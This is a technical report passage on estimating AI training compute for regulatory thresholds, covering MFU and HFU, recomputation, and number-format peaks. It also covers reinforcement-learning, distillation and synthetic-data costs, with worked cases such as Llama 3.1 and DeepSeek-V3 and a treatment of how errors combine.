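Even a genuine MFU figure works in the formula only if it was calculated with the same peak speed and hours that the formula uses. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* states that it calculates MFU for its FP4 runs using the BF16 peak. A reader who multiplied that percentage by the FP4 peak, which is four times as high, would get four times the true compute. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training systems, calculates MFU on Google's TPUs only over the time the chips spent on model arithmetic. If that was 80% of the run, multiplying the figure by the full running time would overstate compute by 25%.

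### How recomputation changes the figure

With full activation recomputation, the computer stores only a few of the intermediate results (activations) that the backward pass needs and reruns the whole forward pass to recover the rest. This adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, raising the total by a third to 8ND.

Korthikanti and colleagues at Nvidia ran a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s with full recomputation and measured an MFU of 42.1%. The HFU is eight sixths of that, or about 56%. For a 30-day run, the hardware formula gives 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP with MFU and 1.02 × 10^24 with HFU. The Commission leaves recomputation out of its total, so an EU provider needs MFU. HFU is the right choice for the wider count that Casper and colleagues propose.

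Many teams now repeat only the steps whose results take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute. Korthikanti and colleagues calculate that this adds 2.7% to the operations for GPT-3 and 1.6% for the 530-billion-parameter model. In their tests of this method, HFU was at most about two percentage points above MFU, so confusing the two would change a compute estimate only slightly.

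The extra time that recomputation takes is a poor guide to the extra operations it performs. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) assumes that full recomputation doubles the time of the forward pass. When Korthikanti and colleagues timed a single layer with full recomputation, it took 39% longer overall instead of the expected 33%, partly because the normal backward pass overlaps arithmetic with communication.

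### Why MFU gives back the architecture-based estimate

A hardware-based estimate seems to offer a second opinion on 6ND. With MFU as the utilization, it usually doesn't, because the training software calculates MFU from the model's architecture. Leaving out attention, the formula becomes

chips × time × peak × (tokens per second × 6 × parameters) ÷ (chips × peak) = 6 × parameters × tokens

The number of chips and the peak speed cancel out, so a wrong peak speed doesn't affect the result if it appears in both places. But if the parameter count is wrong, both estimates will be wrong by the same factor and still agree.

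Pedersen and colleagues found a case of this at Nvidia. A job training a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on 288 H100s had a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the company's most efficient jobs. The model compressed each token from 2,048 values to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the software counted the experts' operations as if they received all 2,048. The corrected MFU was 18%. Using 54% in the hardware formula would have overstated compute almost threefold, and the software's own operation count would have matched the inflated result.

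The close match for Beam has the same limitation. Reflection calculates MFU from 6 × active parameters × tokens, so the agreement between the two estimates is evidence that the hours and the lost time are right, but not that 23.4 billion is the correct number of active parameters.

Reflection also leaves attention out of its MFU. That matters little in pre-training, where attention takes about 2% of the operations. In the next stage of training, Reflection lengthened the context, and MFU fell to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000, probably in part because the calculation omits attention. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on Nvidia's training software, puts attention at more than 69% of operations for contexts above 64,000 tokens. A compute estimate based on the 7.7% would omit the attention operations, as 6ND does.

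### Measuring utilization on the chip

An independent estimate needs a measurement that doesn't use the parameter count. Nvidia's chips have counters that record the share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active. Pedersen and colleagues multiply that share by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum, since a hot or power-limited chip slows down, to get what they call Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU). If the tensor cores are active in 40% of cycles and the clock runs at 90% of its maximum, OFU is 36%.

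This measure has its own errors, most of which make it too high:

- Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. For large matrices, the padding typically adds 2–5% to the operations, and up to 12% in the worst cases. For small ones, it can add more than 50%.
- The counters include recomputation, so OFU is closer to HFU than to MFU.
- They also include steps that the team later loses in a crash, and anything else that runs on the chip.
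- They miss arithmetic outside the tensor cores, but matrix multiplications account for 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer.

The counters measure activity regardless of number format, so converting the percentage into FLOP requires knowing which format the chip was using and multiplying by its peak throughput for that format.

Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the reported MFU for 608 training jobs on H100s in August and September 2025. The averages were 25.0% and 25.1%, but for individual jobs the two differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points. That is a quarter of the typical value, not far below the Commission's 30% margin. The two agreed better for big jobs. The average difference was below five points in every group of jobs with at least 768 chips, and below three in most of these groups.

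In the 288-chip case, the counters showed 26%, which was low enough to show that the 54% figure was wrong but still well above the corrected MFU of 18%. Counters are therefore good for catching errors of a factor of two or three, but less suited to determining whether a run is 10% above or below a threshold.

In another of their examples, a model for generating images and video, trained on 256 GB200s, had a reported MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. The team found that its software had left out recomputation, and adding it raised the 26% to 33%. Pedersen and colleagues present this as a corrected MFU, but under the standard definition it is HFU, because it includes recomputation. The original 26% was the right figure for estimating a compute total that excludes recomputation.

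### Utilization in recent runs

When nobody has measured utilization, estimators often assume 30–50%, the range that Epoch AI gives for large runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives a wider range of 20–60%. Measurements since 2024 suggest that 30–50% is now too high for many runs.

| Run | Year | Chip and format | MFU | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | H100, BF16 | 38–43% | Meta |
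| 608 research jobs at Nvidia, average | 2025 | H100, against the BF16 peak | 25% | Pedersen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3, speed test | 2026 | H100, FP8 | 19% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| DeepSeek-V3, speed test | 2026 | GB200, FP8 | 21% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| Beam, pre-training | 2026 | GB300, BF16 | 18% (21% when running steadily) | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

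The usual utilization range still fits a well-tuned dense model on H100s in BF16, such as Llama, but it doesn't fit Beam. At 40% utilization over all 21.9 days, the hardware formula gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP for Beam's pre-training, which is three times too high. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates would conclude from this figure that the model had crossed the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

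Newer chips do arithmetic much faster, but memory and the connections between chips haven't sped up as much, so the chips spend more time waiting. Mixture-of-experts models add to the waiting because they have to send each token to the chips that hold the right experts. Beam combines a new chip with this kind of model, so its low figure can't show how much each contributes.

For FP8, the choice of peak explains much of the difference. The DeepSeek-V3 test on H100s reached 368 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 37% of the BF16 peak, within the usual range, but only 19% of the FP8 peak. On GB200s, the test reached 1,048 TFLOP/s per chip, or 42% of the BF16 peak and 21% of the FP8 peak. An estimator who takes the FP8 peak from the specification sheet and still assumes 40% utilization will therefore get about twice the true compute. These were short tests by the chips' maker, and a run of several weeks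 with crashes and restarts would probably have lower utilization.

Utilization also varies a lot within one company. The Nvidia jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, and those on 5,888 chips averaged 14%. Software settings can matter as much as scale. In one 256-chip job, a forgotten debugging option kept the tensor cores idle for most of each step, and removing it raised OFU 2.5-fold.

Other kinds of model can fall much further outside the range. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured an MFU of 1.43% for a video recommendation model on Nvidia A800s. Such models spend most of their time looking up stored values, which takes almost no arithmetic. Assuming an MFU of 40% for this model would overstate its compute 28-fold.

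To forecast compute, a developer should use the utilization from an earlier run of a similar model on the same cluster, then replace it with the measured value once training starts. An outsider without such a figure should give a range. For a recent mixture-of-experts model, 15–40% is more realistic than 30–50%, though only a few developers have published measurements.

### Runs that mix number formats

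The right peak throughput is easy to choose for most mixed-precision training. Reflection, for example, kept some sensitive values in FP32 but did most of its arithmetic in BF16, so the BF16 peak is the one to use.

Choosing the peak throughput is harder if the matrix multiplications themselves use several formats. If the format changes from one phase to the next, *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using the peak for each phase. If a chip runs two formats at once, such as FP16 for training and FP8 for generating text, monitoring tools can't separate them, so the experts would assume the peak of the lowest-precision format. This may overstate the total, but they would rather overstate a model's risk than miss a risky model.

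How much it overstates depends on the mix. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak by dividing the total operations by the time they would take if each format ran at its own peak:

effective peak = total FLOP ÷ sum of (FLOP in each format ÷ peak for that format)

If an H100 performs 70% of its operations in FP8 and 30% in BF16, its effective peak is 1,522 TFLOP/s. Under the experts' rule, the figure would be 1,979 TFLOP/s, which is 30% too high, an error equal to the Commission's entire margin. If a GB200 performs 10% of its operations in FP4 and the rest in BF16, its effective peak is 2,703 TFLOP/s, and the FP4 peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s is 3.7 times that.

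A faster number format shouldn't automatically raise the compute estimate. In a run on 6,144 GB200s at Nvidia, the team trained with a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16, and switched to BF16 alone several times to find faults. The speed in FLOP/s stayed roughly the same. An estimator who assumed a fixed utilization and used the FP4 peak for the mixed periods would have credited them with up to four times as many operations per hour as the BF16 periods.

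The experts' rule gives a reasonable quick upper limit. If the total stays below the threshold even with the highest peak, the exact mix of formats doesn't matter. Otherwise, the provider needs the share of operations in each format, which it can usually get from the training software's settings and a short profile of one training step.

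## Counting reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data

The 6ND formula assumes that every token goes through a forward and a backward pass of the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data generation, much of the work is generating or reading text, which takes only a forward pass. A different model often does this work, and teams discard much of the text. The hardware formula also becomes less reliable, because chips reach a much smaller share of their peak speed when generating text than when training on it.

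### Why generating text takes so long

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, plus attention. This is a third of the compute needed to train on the same token, but it can take longer. A chip can process thousands of tokens at once in training because the text already exists, whereas a model generates an answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the active parameters from memory again, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. Generating many answers at once helps because the chip can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, but memory limits the number of answers.

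### The cost of one reinforcement-learning step

In a typical step, the model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. A program may check the answers, which takes almost no compute, or a reward model may score them. Many teams also run a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model, over the answers to keep the new version from drifting too far. The model then trains on the answers that pass a filter. The compute for the step is roughly

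2 × N × tokens generated + 2 × M × tokens scored + 6 × N × tokens trained on

where N is the number of active parameters in the model and M is the number in a reward or reference model. Each of those models needs its own term. If the team trains on the same answers twice, their tokens count twice in the last term.

Suppose a model with 30 billion active parameters generates 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The answers average 10,000 tokens each, which makes 80 million tokens in total. A reference model of the same size and a reward model with 10 billion parameters process all of these tokens, and a filter keeps 60% of them.

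| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2 × 30 billion × 80 million | 4.8 × 10^18 |
| Reference model | 2 × 30 billion × 80 million | 4.8 × 10^18 |
| Reward model | 2 × 10 billion × 80 million | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Training | 6 × 30 billion × 48 million | 8.6 × 10^18 |
| **Total** | | **2.0 × 10^19** |

Applying 6ND to the kept tokens would give only the training row, which is less than half of the total. If the model has a width of 6,400, attention adds about 13% at this answer length, which brings the step to 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

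The filter can change the total a lot. When all the answers to a prompt get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) drop such prompts in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which reduces the training term. DAPO instead samples new prompts until the batch is full again. If the team in the example did this, it would generate 133 million tokens to keep 80 million, and the whole step would take two-thirds more compute.

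The settings of a run are not enough to calculate its compute. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compares training methods under matching settings but doesn't claim that they used equal compute, because the models may learn to write answers of different lengths and the filter may keep different amounts of data. A developer therefore needs to log separately how many tokens were generated, scored and trained on.

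### The same step in accelerator-hours

Suppose the job log shows that the step took 24 minutes on 128 H100s, or 51 H100-hours. At the 40% utilization that people often assume for pre-training, the hardware formula gives 7.3 × 10^19 FLOP, over three times the count above.

The gap comes from the chips that generate text. If 96 of the 128 chips only generate text, they perform 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP in that time, including attention, which is 4% of their peak. The other 32 score and train at 37% of peak. Utilization for the whole job is therefore 12%, and using that figure in the formula gives the right answer.

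Published runs show equally low utilization. Khatri and colleagues used 80 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for a typical run, 64 to generate and 16 to train. Scoring took almost no compute. Generation needs 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and training needs 6, so if the model trained on every answer, each training chip must have done 12 times as much arithmetic as each generating chip.

Their figures also give an upper limit on utilization. The model had 8 billion parameters and generated 768 answers per step, and about 1,000 steps took 1,500 GPU-hours. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length of 16,384 tokens, prompt included, utilization would have been about 8% of the BF16 peak. Assuming 40% utilization for the largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, would therefore probably overstate its compute at least fivefold.

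In the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The run by Khatri and colleagues fits the lower range better.

GPU-hour counts can also be too low. *DeepTrans* (2025), on training a translation model, reports 2,000 GPU-hours on 16 chips, eight of which only ran the reward model. An estimate based on the training chips alone would miss half of the hours. Timers inside the training software also miss some time. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), the step timer for a mathematics run shows 715 GPU-seconds per step, but the team had its three GPUs for 809, or 13% more. For the paper's other four runs, the difference was between 1% and 9%.

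### Agents that wait for tools

An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns and uses tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The agent has to wait while a tool runs. If it writes 30,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second and makes 60 tool calls of ten seconds each, it spends ten minutes writing and ten minutes waiting. Developers can keep the chips busy by running many agents on them at once, but some chips may still sit idle until the slowest agents finish. When that happens, the hardware formula should use an even lower utilization figure.

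Agents also read far more than they write. Each web page or error message adds tokens to the context, and reading each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Chips normally store the intermediate results for everything the agent has read. If the software discards them during a tool call to free memory, the model has to read the whole context again. If this happens at every call, a context that grows evenly to 30,000 tokens over 60 calls requires processing about 900,000 tokens. Counting only the tokens in the final transcript would miss nearly all of this work.

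Long tasks also increase the compute used by attention. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests that one attempt at a task near the limit of a model's abilities may take more than a million output tokens and yield a single pass or fail. For the 30-billion-parameter model above, the parameters would account for 6 × 10^16 FLOP per attempt. If every token could attend to all earlier ones, attention would raise the total to 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP, 14 times as much. Most agents would need less, because developers usually shorten or summarize the context during the task.

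### Distillation

When a student model learns from a teacher's predictions, both models process the same text. The teacher makes a forward pass and the student trains, so the compute is

2 × teacher parameters × tokens + 6 × student parameters × tokens

If a teacher with 200 billion active parameters helps train a 10-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens, the student's training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP and the teacher's forward passes take 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher uses more compute than the student whenever it has more than three times as many active parameters.

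In this kind of distillation, the teacher processes existing text without generating any, so its chips can run about as efficiently as in training. A team can also store the teacher's predictions and use them to train several students. The teacher then runs only once, and the records should link each student to that job.

### Synthetic data with a low acceptance rate

For synthetic data, the compute per kept token is 2 × N FLOP divided by the share of tokens kept, where N is the number of parameters in the model that generates the data. If a 30-billion-parameter model writes 100 billion tokens and the team keeps 10%, generation takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP in total, or 6 × 10^11 FLOP per kept token.

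| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing all the text | 2 × 30 billion × 100 billion | 6 × 10^21 |
| Filtering it with a 10-billion-parameter model | 2 × 10 billion × 100 billion | 2 × 10^21 |
| Training once on the kept tokens | 6 × 30 billion × 10 billion | 1.8 × 10^21 |

Making the dataset takes more than four times as much compute as training on it once. An estimate based only on the finished dataset, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, would be 6 × 10^20 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used just to generate the text.

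Real acceptance rates can be nearly as low. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports giving 5,000 travel-planning tasks to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which has about 37 billion active parameters, and keeping 1,198 of the results (24%). A 7-billion-parameter model was then trained on the kept results for four epochs. If the rejected attempts were as long as the kept ones, generating the data took almost twice as much compute as the training.

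That condition may not hold, because failed attempts often run until they reach the length limit. The acceptance rate should therefore be calculated from token counts, not sample counts. If nobody logged the rejected samples, accelerator-hours can still give an upper limit on the compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, reports 5,000 Nvidia H800 GPU-hours for creating a fine-tuning dataset. Even at the chip's full BF16 speed, that is less than 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

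### Data bought through another company's API

Many developers generate synthetic data by paying to prompt another company's model through its API. They usually don't know the model's size or what hardware it runs on. Casper and colleagues recommend making a reasonable estimate of the compute from context and the market price of compute, and point out that an auditor can at least check what the developer paid.

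One estimate uses the billed token counts, which are better than the length of the text received because providers often charge for reasoning they don't show. Suppose a company buys 5 billion output tokens. If the model has between 20 billion and 1 trillion active parameters, generating them took between 2 × 10^20 and 1 × 10^22 FLOP, plus the compute for attention and for reading the prompts.

The price gives a ceiling that doesn't depend on the model's size:

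FLOP ≤ amount paid ÷ price of a chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed

At $10 per million tokens, the company paid $50,000. Denain and Wu put the price of a GPU-hour at $1.50 to $3.00. At $1.50, $50,000 would rent 33,000 H100-hours, which can deliver at most 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in BF16. This is about 1% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the company doesn't need a better estimate unless its total is already very close to the threshold. By the same calculation, a bill of less than about $420,000 (or $210,000 if the seller might use FP8) can't add more than a tenth of the threshold to the total.

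The ceiling fails if the seller charges less than its costs or uses chips that deliver more operations per dollar than an H100. It is also a poor central estimate, because profit margins vary widely. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* lists R1 at $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI's o1, which performed about as well, at $60. Converting o1's price at $2 per GPU-hour and 10% utilization would imply a model with about 5 trillion active parameters. The same conversion works well for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek sold at close to cost. Its original price of $1.10 per million tokens gives 2.0 × 10^17 FLOP, and a count from its 37 billion active parameters gives about 1.5 × 10^17.

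### DeepSeek-R1 and the figure of one fifth

The same Epoch AI article is the source of the widely repeated claim that R1's reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. The article appeared before DeepSeek had published the batch size. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 steps, with 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions per step, as in earlier DeepSeek work. At 4,000 tokens per answer, that gave 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero, the first version. Epoch AI named the batch size as the largest source of uncertainty and warned that the result could be too high by a factor of two.

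The error turned out to be much larger. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, each step used 16 answers to each of only 32 questions, 128 times fewer answers than Epoch AI had assumed. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the model wrote 5.3 million answers. The answers grew longer during training, so their average length is uncertain. If the average was between 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, the formula above gives roughly 1–3 × 10^22 FLOP, including attention and a reference model. That is less than 1% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used for pre-training.

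The hardware figures also rule out the original estimate. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800-hours, which could deliver at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in BF16. Reaching the original estimate in FP8 would have required 85% utilization. The revised count implies 3–8% of the BF16 peak. Epoch AI had considered utilization of around 5% unrealistic.

Long answers probably explain much of this. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and each round of writing and training took about 18 minutes. A single answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers. Many chips may have been mostly idle while the longest answers finished.

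Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pre-training compute, measured in GPU-hours. The share of FLOP is several times smaller because generation uses the chips inefficiently. Anyone who quotes a share for post-training should state whether it is a share of GPU-hours or of FLOP.

### How large post-training has become

Older forms of post-training used very little compute compared with pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 3 405B's preference tuning, or about 0.001% of pre-training. This figure counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token (6 for training and 2 for the reference model) over 150 million tokens, but leaves out writing and rating the answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the experts guess that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1% of pre-training.

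Generating synthetic data can take far more compute, as it did for phi-4. Epoch AI's figure of 25% for phi-4 is uncertain because Microsoft generated the data with GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't published.

Teams also tend to run post-training stages several times. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning of an open model with four learning rates, each tried on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The job logs therefore contain about 37,000 GPU-hours for this stage, but each version used only about 9,200 of them.

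Evidence of how much compute the leading developers use for reinforcement learning is mostly indirect. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described the amount as generally small next to pre-training. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that the laboratories were focused on scaling up reinforcement learning. None of these sources gives reinforcement learning's share of training compute for a current frontier model.

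Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, states that 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open base model. This is the highest published share. If the other 15% is the base model's own training, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as the base model's developer did. Cursor doesn't separate reinforcement learning from the other training, or say whether it measured FLOP or chip-hours.

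| Model and stage | Compared with pre-training | Unit | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B, preference tuning | 0.001% | FLOP | *Training Compute Thresholds* |
| Llama 3.1 405B, supervised fine-tuning | about 1% | FLOP | *Training Compute Thresholds* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | under 1% | FLOP | worked above |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 3.8% | GPU-hours | *DeepSeek-R1* |
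| phi-4, synthetic data | about 25% | FLOP | Epoch AI |
| Composer 2.5, all training after the base model | about 570% | not stated | Cursor |

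## Comparing the two estimates and stating the error

A developer that estimates training compute both by counting operations and from chip-hours will rarely get the same total. In published comparisons, the two estimates often differ by 40% and sometimes by close to a factor of two. The European Commission allows an error of 30%, and whether a provider can meet that limit depends on why the estimates differ.

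### How closely the two methods agree

*Training Compute Thresholds* compares the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information for both. The estimates differed 1.4-fold (± 0.68), with an R² of 0.897. R² is the share of the variation in one set of estimates that the other set accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. In its 2022 guide, Epoch AI tried both methods on a few models and found gaps of up to 1.7-fold. It concludes that the two estimates are usually within a factor of two of each other. The widest gap among the five systems in OpenAI's 2018 analysis was about 1.4-fold.

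The experts' caption omits which method gave the higher figure and what the ± 0.68 measures. If it is a standard deviation, roughly a third of the models would have a ratio below 0.7 or above 2.1. The R² is even less informative, because a high one is easy to get when the models differ enormously in size. If the experts fitted the logarithms, as is usual for compute, and the models were spread evenly over four powers of ten, an R² of 0.897 would still mean that points typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of 2.3.

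These samples also mix runs that have a published MFU with runs that don't. A published MFU is usually calculated from the parameter count, so a hardware-based estimate that uses it partly repeats the architecture-based one, and the two agree more closely than independent estimates would. When no utilization figure has been published, the estimator assumes one, and the gap mostly reflects the error in that assumption. A developer with its own measurements should get a smaller gap. The published averages therefore don't show how large a gap a developer should expect in its own run.

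Agreement between the two estimates does not prove that either is right. The experts stress that both methods only approximate the operations performed, which also depend on drivers, compilers and the chip's instruction set. The samples consist of models whose developers were unusually open, and Epoch AI's sample predates the widespread use of FP8 training and long reinforcement-learning stages.

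### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published enough about this model to compare the methods in detail. Its model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million H100-hours. The card's total of 39.3 million covers three models, and using it would raise the estimate by 27%. At the H100's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, 30.84 million hours could deliver 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists an MFU of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% for the long sequences late in training. Meta didn't need activation recomputation for the 8,192-token sequences that made up most of the run, so the difference between MFU and HFU hardly matters. The architecture-based estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using 6ND, or up to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP when attention is included.

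| MFU | Hardware-based estimate | Above 6ND | Above the count with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 4.2 × 10^25 | 10% | 3% |
| 41% | 4.5 × 10^25 | 19% | 11% |
| 43% | 4.7 × 10^25 | 25% | 16% |

All three results are too high, probably because Meta's MFU figures describe training that is running normally, while the card's hours cover the "total GPU time required for training". If the average MFU was 41% and the count with attention is right, the chips spent about 90% of those hours on steps that contributed to the final model. Crashes may explain only a little of the rest, since the experts cite an estimate that a chip failure every three hours lowered Llama 3's utilization by about 1%. The hours may also include post-training, but the card doesn't break down its total for each model.

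The way MFU counts attention could also explain part of the gap. Nvidia's instructions for a speed test of the same model use 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. The parameters alone account for 1.98 × 10^16. Adding attention to earlier tokens brings the total to 2.07 × 10^16, and adding attention to the hidden later tokens brings it to 2.15 × 10^16, so Nvidia evidently counts the hidden ones. If Meta did the same, its 41% would be 39% without the hidden tokens, and the hardware-based estimate would drop to 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 6% above the architecture-based one.

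The methods agree much less closely for the smaller Llama models on the same card. The table uses an assumed total of about 15 trillion tokens for each model, the size Meta gives for its training data. The last column shows what an outsider would get by assuming 40% utilization.

| Model | 6ND | H100-hours | Implied utilization | Estimate at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 35% | 4.4 × 10^25 |
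| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | 25% | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.46 million | 14% | 2.1 × 10^24 |

The gap between the two estimates grows from 1.2-fold for the largest model to 2.9-fold for the smallest. Either the smaller models ran less efficiently or their hours include more work outside pre-training. For the 70B model, raising the assumed utilization from 40% to 41% moves the hours-based estimate from 9.97 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which crosses the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The architecture-based estimate is well below both figures.

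### DeepSeek-V3

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training. The 6ND formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP from these figures. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same peak speeds for training, so at peak speed the chips could have done 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in BF16 or 1.9 × 10^25 in FP8 in that time.

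The count from the architecture is therefore 35% of the BF16 peak and 17% of the FP8 peak. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, so 17% is closer to the right utilization for the hardware formula. An outsider who used the FP8 peak and assumed 40% utilization would get 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2.3 times the count from the architecture.

Each input needs its own check:

- **Parameters.** V3 has 671 billion parameters in total. Using that number would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which the chips could have delivered only by running at three times their FP8 peak.
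- **Hours.** DeepSeek also reports 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplied by 14.8, that is exactly 2.664 million, so the published total may be a rate times the number of tokens, and could leave out time lost to crashes.
- **Speed.** The inputs imply 343 TFLOP/s per chip. Nvidia's later speed test of the same model on H100s reached 368, so the figure is plausible.
- **Omissions.** 6ND leaves out attention and an extra module that V3 trained to predict a second token ahead. The true operation count, and with it the utilization, is probably somewhat higher.

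The GPU-hours show that a count of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is physically reasonable for V3 and that 6.0 × 10^25 is not. They can't prove on their own that V3 is below 10^25 FLOP, because a run at 53% of the FP8 peak would have reached it. They also don't provide a second estimate of V3's compute, since the utilization comes from the operation count.

### Where the errors come from

The sizes in this table are rough and based on the runs and mistakes described so far. A developer should replace them with its own.

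| Source of error | Developer with good logs | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Under 1% | About 10% from a rounded name; severalfold if unpublished |
| Tokens processed | About 1% | Up to 20% if the batch size changed; severalfold if unpublished |
| Attention | 1–5%, mostly from hidden tokens | Up to 10% for a large model; sixfold for a small one with long sequences |
| Chip-hours | 1–3% after removing lost time | 10–30% |
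| Peak speed | Close to zero for one format; a few percent for a measured mix | Twofold, or fourfold if FP4 is possible |
| Utilization | 5–15% if measured on the chips | About 25% for a dense model; two- to threefold for a mixture-of-experts model |
| Reinforcement learning | 5–10% with token logs | Tenfold or more, as with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Synthetic data | About 10% if made in-house; severalfold if bought | Often unknown |

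Some of these errors have a known direction. Counting unproductive hours always raises a hardware-based estimate, and leaving out attention always lowers an architecture-based one. The developer should correct for these errors before calculating a margin, and include only the remaining uncertainty in it.

### Combining the errors

In a product such as 6ND, small independent relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the parameters are uncertain by 1%, the tokens by 1% and the allowance for attention by 4%, the combined error is √(1² + 1² + 4²), or about 4%. Most of that comes from the attention allowance, so halving the uncertainty in the token count would barely reduce the combined error.

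When a total sums several stages, the developer first converts each stage's error into FLOP. In this example, amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP. The developer generated the synthetic data with its own models, but the logs are incomplete.

| Stage | Estimate | Error | Error in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 4% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Synthetic data | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
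| **Total** | **9.0** | **7%** | **0.61** |

The synthetic data makes up a ninth of the total compute but causes most of the error, so better logs of its generation would reduce the error more than a more detailed count of pre-training.

The 7% assumes that the errors are independent. If all three were in the same direction, they would add up to 0.98, or 11%. Some errors are shared between stages. For example, pre-training and reinforcement learning use the same parameter count, so a mistake in that count would shift the estimates for both in the same direction. A careful developer adds shared errors directly and uses the square-root rule for the rest.

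For an outsider's larger errors, percentages stop working, because an estimate can be three times too high but can't be 300% too low. The same rule then applies to the logarithms of the factors. If the hours are uncertain by a factor of 1.3, the peak speed by 2 and the utilization by 2, the combined factor is

e^√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 2.8

If all three errors pointed the same way, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 5.2.

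### What outsiders can achieve

Epoch AI gives the entries in its database one of three confidence labels, each representing a 90% interval. The last column shows these intervals for an estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Label | Interval | Typical reason | Range for 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold either way | The developer published the details, or only utilization is missing | 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 |
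| Likely | 10-fold | A further detail, such as the number format, is missing | 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | 31-fold | Training time and hardware are educated guesses, as for GPT-4 | 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^26 |

Even the narrowest interval includes the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the widest also includes California's. A developer whose estimate had a 10% error would put the same model's training compute between 4.5 and 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

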